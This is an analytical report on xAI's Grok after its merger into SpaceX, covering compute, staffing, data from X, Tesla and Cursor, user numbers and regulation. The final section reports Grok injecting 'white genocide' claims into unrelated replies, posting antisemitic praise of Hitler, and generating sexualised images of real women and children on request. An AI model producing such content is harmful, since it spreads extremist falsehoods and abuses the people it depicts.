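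He was blunter inside the company. In August he told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind", according to Pearl's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (2026), which summarises a report based on five anonymous insiders. In November he reportedly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026). The name may have been a joke or a way to goad the engineers, so it is weak evidence of a change in strategy.

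The cuts to projects are better evidence. In November SpaceX laid off around 60 people, most of the team working on its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. But a company might also close down a side product to concentrate on its main model.

SpaceX cites a more favourable measure of Grok's progress in its prospectus. It says Grok reached frontier-level scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, within two years of its first release and faster than rivals had. That is impressive for a company founded in 2023, and owning a large cluster probably helped. But it is one test, and xAI could also learn from methods older labs had already worked out.

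### Too few people for the chips

Staff shortages may explain Grok's position better than anything about the data centres. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data, has traditionally used much of the compute. By mid-May 2026 xAI's pre-training team had fewer than five people, down from more than twenty a year earlier, according to an insider quoted in reporting summarised by Huxiu. The Grok Code project had gone through at least four leaders within months. An employee had also accidentally deleted important training data for the coding product, losing two or three weeks of work.

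To fill the gaps, Musk planned for the French lab Mistral to help with pre-training and Cursor with the later stages. Talks with Mistral broke down after a few weeks.

xAI also spent months training its coding model on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation, according to the same reporting. Anthropic cut off its access in January, but some engineers reportedly carried on through personal accounts and an intermediary until May. Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had partly used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and said the practice was common in the industry. If the reports about Claude are right, what xAI lacked was mainly know-how and good training data. More chips would not have supplied either.

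This explanation is hard to separate from the technical one, because good engineers might have made the mixed chips work together, and frustration with the hardware may have driven some people away. Either way, xAI had a great deal of compute and still fell behind, which counts against SpaceX's view that control of the physical infrastructure will decide who leads in AI.

### Two readings of the rent

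The rentals are good evidence that SpaceX built something valuable. Even Google, which has its own chips, rented capacity. Anthropic expanded its agreements after using the capacity for several months, which it would have been unlikely to do if the machines worked badly. Scarcity explains part of the price, but SpaceX had capacity to rent out during the shortage because it had built quickly.

The rentals also support the landlord argument that Grok couldn't earn as much from the chips as Anthropic can. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic says it makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. That is less than the threefold return Thompson estimated for SpaceX's chips, but it is an average across all of Anthropic's suppliers.

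Both readings can be true, and the second does not mean that SpaceX has abandoned Grok. The company's total capacity has grown so quickly that it could rent out more and still leave Grok with as much as before, and the rent helps pay for Grok's research. When Colossus 1 proved awkward for training, xAI could rent it out at a high price because it owned the site, which offset part of the cost of its mistake.

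Owning Colossus has not yet given xAI a better model than Anthropic's. Grok 5 will be a fairer test, since SpaceX has been training it at Colossus 2, without the mixture of chips that caused trouble at Colossus 1. Whether SpaceX ends its agreements with Anthropic will also be informative, because it should want the chips back if Grok 5 attracts enough users. It can give notice from January.

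## What X, Tesla and Cursor add in data and users

Compute has not put Grok ahead, so the group's case for matching Google also depends on the data and users its other businesses can provide. xAI can train models on posts from X and code from Cursor. Grok can also look up new posts when it answers a question, without being retrained. X can also introduce Grok to people who would not have looked for it.

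### X's posts as training data

SpaceX says X gets about 350 million posts a day and calls Grok's access to them a "key competitive differentiator". The amount of new writing is much smaller, because SpaceX also counts reposts, AI-generated posts and Grok's own interactions with users. In 2023 X reported 500 million posts a day, of which 100 million were original and 100 million were replies, according to Social Media Today. If the proportions haven't changed, X now gets about 140 million new posts and replies a day.

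At 30 tokens per post, that would still be about 1.5 trillion tokens a year, a tenth of what Meta used to train its Llama 3 models in 2024. But short posts contain little code or careful reasoning, and coding and reasoning are the skills labs most want to improve in their models.

Other developers can't use these posts in the same way. In June 2025 X changed its developer agreement to forbid anyone from using its content to train or fine-tune a foundation model. But rivals have substitutes. Google owns YouTube, and both Google and OpenAI signed deals in 2024 to use posts from the discussion site Reddit.

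There seems to be no public evidence that X's posts have made Grok a better model, only the company's claim. SpaceX attributes Grok's performance to both X's data and its own compute, so it is unclear how much each contributed. xAI could measure the effect of X's posts by training two copies of a small model, one with the posts and one without, but it has published no such comparison.

The closest independent experiment found that training on some X posts can weaken a model's reasoning. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave small open models further training on posts from X. One model's score on a reasoning test fell from 74.9 to 57.2 as the share of short, very popular posts rose from zero to 100%. The comparison posts also came from X, so the experiment shows that the choice of posts matters, not that X's data harms Grok. xAI can filter out the bad posts.

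European privacy law further limits the supply of training data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X for the whole EU because X's European headquarters is in Dublin. In 2024 the commission went to court to stop X training Grok on Europeans' posts without their consent, according to Engadget's *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data*. The case ended when X promised to stop permanently, according to The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again*, but the promise covered only posts that X had processed between May 7 and August 1 of that year.

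In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a new inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The commission does not appear to have published a decision by early December 2026. If it rules against X, xAI could lose many posts in European languages but would still have those from the rest of the world.

### Live posts, and what the merger added

Live search is probably the more useful part of X's data. When someone asks about a football match or an earthquake, Grok can search X and use the latest posts in its answer. People often post about an event before any news site has covered it, and a rival's chatbot can't use that information until a news site reports it or the posts are quoted elsewhere. The advantage shrinks within hours, and it doesn't help with most coding or office work. Early posts are also often wrong, so Grok has to separate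 the reliable ones from the rest.

xAI had all this before it bought X. Grok could already search X when it came out in November 2023, and the first Irish case, about training, was over by the time of the merger. Owning X made the access more secure, because X's shareholders could no longer ask for a better price or offer the posts to another lab. But Musk already controlled both companies, so there was little risk of that. The merger did more for X's finances than for Grok's data.

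### How many people use Grok

SpaceX reported 550 million monthly active users in March 2026. The figure covers registered users of X or Grok, although Social Media Today treats it as the audience of X alone. SpaceX tries to avoid double-counting people who use both. Of the total, 117 million (21%) used Grok's features, whether on X or elsewhere. The other 433 million used X without Grok, so X's own audience was between 433 million and 550 million, below the 600 million X had been claiming.

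| Service | Users | Date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Grok together | 550 million | March 2026 | active in a month |
| Grok's features | 117 million | March 2026 | active in a month |
| ChatGPT | over 900 million | February 2026 | active in a week |
| Gemini app | 1 billion | October 2026 | probably active in a month, Google's usual measure |

OpenAI's weekly count leaves out most people who open ChatGPT only once a month, so the real gap between ChatGPT and Grok is wider than the table suggests. The Gemini figure is seven months newer than Grok's, which favors Google, but Gemini already had more than 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025. None of these figures measures how much people used each service, so someone who asked Grok to explain one post counts the same as someone who used it all day.

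X gives Grok a large potential audience. Grok gained 28 million monthly users in the first quarter of 2026, an increase of 31%. The combined total of X and Grok users grew by 30 million, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the new Grok users were already on X. Still, nearly four in five of the combined users didn't use Grok in a month, even though it was built into X.

Social Media Today reports 6.3 million paid subscribers, or about 1% of the combined users. Of these, 4.4 million had X's Premium plans, which include more use of Grok but also features such as fewer adverts. Only 1.9 million had one of the SuperGrok plans, which are mainly for Grok. OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026, eight times the total for X and Grok.

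X's audience is also worth less to advertisers than it was. X sold $1.8 billion of advertising in 2025, compared with roughly $4 billion at Twitter in 2022, the year Musk bought it.

### Tesla: Grok in cars and a plan for office work

Tesla began putting Grok in its cars in the United States in July 2025. Drivers could talk to it, but at first it couldn't control anything in the car. Tesla later let it set destinations. Grok in Tesla cars is a working product but a small source of users. Tesla has sold roughly 10 million cars, and many of the older ones lack the processor that Grok needs. Even if every Tesla ever sold had Grok and one regular user, those users would equal less than a tenth of Grok's audience in March 2026.

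Tesla's cars supply xAI with some data, because xAI processes what drivers say to Grok. Tesla told owners that it doesn't link these conversations to them or their vehicles. There is no public evidence that Tesla gives xAI recordings from the cars' cameras or data from its Optimus robots. In the section of its prospectus on working with Tesla, SpaceX describes the planned chip factory and a software project called Macrohard, but doesn't mention any exchange of driving or robot data.

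Such data could be valuable for a model that has to understand how objects move, but it would be much less useful for writing code or answering questions.

Macrohard is meant to do office work by reading a computer's screen and using its mouse and keyboard. Musk said in March 2026 that Grok would plan the work, while a faster model from Tesla would react to the last few seconds of screen video. Driving also requires turning video into actions, so Tesla's engineers could help even without sharing any recordings. In June SpaceX still described Macrohard as under development. SpaceX hopes the system will run cheaply on Tesla's chips.

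### Why SpaceX bought Cursor

Cursor, made by the San Francisco startup Anysphere, is a program for writing software with AI agents. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to give Anysphere access to its data centres. In return, Anysphere would contribute staff, datasets and know-how to help improve Grok and perhaps build new models with SpaceX. Both companies would own any joint models, and each could sell them without sharing the proceeds.

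SpaceX also got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. If it didn't, it would owe Cursor $10 billion, most of it a deferred fee for services under the compute agreement, so buying cost about $50 billion more than declining. SpaceX announced the purchase in June and completed it in August. At its listing valuation, the $60 billion in shares equaled a little over 3% of SpaceX.

SpaceX was paying almost entirely for Cursor's product, customers, staff and data, rather than for physical assets or cash. At the end of January, Cursor had $3.1 billion of assets, including $2.7 billion in cash, and $0.55 billion of liabilities.

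SpaceX wanted records of how developers work, including their prompts, repeated attempts and decisions about how to structure a program. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent proposes a change, the developer accepts or edits it, and automated tests show whether the program now works. This gives the lab a task, an attempted answer and a fairly reliable score, which it can use to train the next model. Posts on X rarely come with a comparable score, because likes measure whether people enjoyed a post, which is a poor guide to whether it was right.

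Records of experienced developers checking an agent's output may become more valuable as agents do more of the work. Smith (2026) argues in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that verification is becoming the biggest bottleneck in software development. If so, these records will be useful for training models to do the checking.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor suggests that X's posts had not given xAI what it needed for coding, one of the most profitable uses of AI. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) described the April agreement as part of an effort to catch up with rivals' coding tools. xAI released its first coding agent, Grok Build, only in May, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX paid nearly twice as much for Cursor as the $33 billion X was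 valued at when it merged with xAI, though Cursor's price also covered a fast-growing business and engineers whom xAI badly needed.

A company with plenty of data can still need to buy coding expertise. In 2025, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor, and hire its leaders. But SpaceX paid 25 times as much to buy all of Cursor, and Google already had its own coding products. Anthropic and OpenAI also collect data from their own coding agents, so Cursor mostly gives xAI a kind of data that its main rivals already have.

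Cursor's knowledge of how to train models may matter as much as its users' data. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks to train its Composer 2.5 model as it did for the previous version. These tasks are generated for training rather than collected from customers. Cursor also said its version of Muon, a training method, could do some jobs with half the usual number of chips.

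In July, xAI released Grok 4.5, the first Grok model trained with Cursor, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). A month later, the newsletter The Signal published its favourable verdict on a new Grok model. The timing is consistent with Cursor having helped, but xAI was also moving its training to better hardware, and outsiders can't separate the two effects.

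### From Cursor to Grok Build

SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build" on November 30, 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). xAI had already given that name to its own coding agent. The new product combines Cursor's editor with xAI's command-line tool, and both use the software that Cursor built for running agents.

The change puts Cursor's apparent neutrality at risk. Developers chose it partly because it seemed neutral between AI models, according to Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. Grok Build still offers models from Anthropic, Google and, for now, OpenAI. OpenAI had planned to withdraw its models on November 12 but postponed this without setting a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

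Rival models help keep developers on Grok Build, but they limit what xAI gets from it. When a developer uses Claude there, Anthropic's model handles the request, and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of Claude's answers to train competing models. If SpaceX pushed everyone towards Grok, it would face fewer restrictions on using the data, but customers who prefer Claude could move to Anthropic's own coding tool. The best outcome for xAI would be a Grok model good enough that developers chose it even with rival models available.

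### When Grok's failures appear on X

Grok answers people publicly on X, so its mistakes can spread immediately. In May 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them. That July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments. xAI deleted posts and apologised. It said a faulty update had made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. Grok's live connection to X, which SpaceX presents as its advantage, was part of the cause of the July incident.

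The most serious case began at the end of 2025, when users replied to photographs of women and children on X by asking Grok to undress them. Grok posted the altered pictures in the same public threads. X first let only paying subscribers generate images in replies, then said in mid-January that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Malaysia cut off access to Grok for nearly two weeks and Indonesia for about three.

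The scale of image generation makes such abuse hard to prevent. SpaceX says that its image and video generator produced about 10 billion images a month in the first quarter of 2026. If only one in 10,000 were abusive, that would be a million a month. Grok gained 28 million users that quarter despite the scandal, and some of them may have come for the image tools.

Regulators have pursued X and Grok together. The European Commission opened a case in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into the sexualised images, including those of children. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using people's personal data in this way and assessed the risks beforehand, according to GRC Report's *Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe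 of Grok & AI-Generated Harm* (2026). By then, UK regulators were also investigating and France had begun criminal proceedings. The Irish regulator does not appear to have decided by early December.

With Grok built into X, one group is responsible for both making the images and hosting them, and a restriction on either product can affect the other. A separate chatbot company could have produced the same images, and its users could have posted them on X, but that company would have answered for making them and X for hosting them.

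The mergers have also raised the maximum fine X could face for breaking EU privacy law. Ireland can fine a company up to 4% of its global revenue (Reuters, *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data*, 2025), and EU courts base that limit on the revenue of the whole corporate group. For the AI segment alone, 4% of 2025 revenue would be about $130 million. For all of SpaceX, it would be about $750 million, and the limit based on 2026 revenue could exceed $1 billion, partly because of the rent from Anthropic. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, however. Ireland fined the company €450,000 in 2020, when it was still Twitter.
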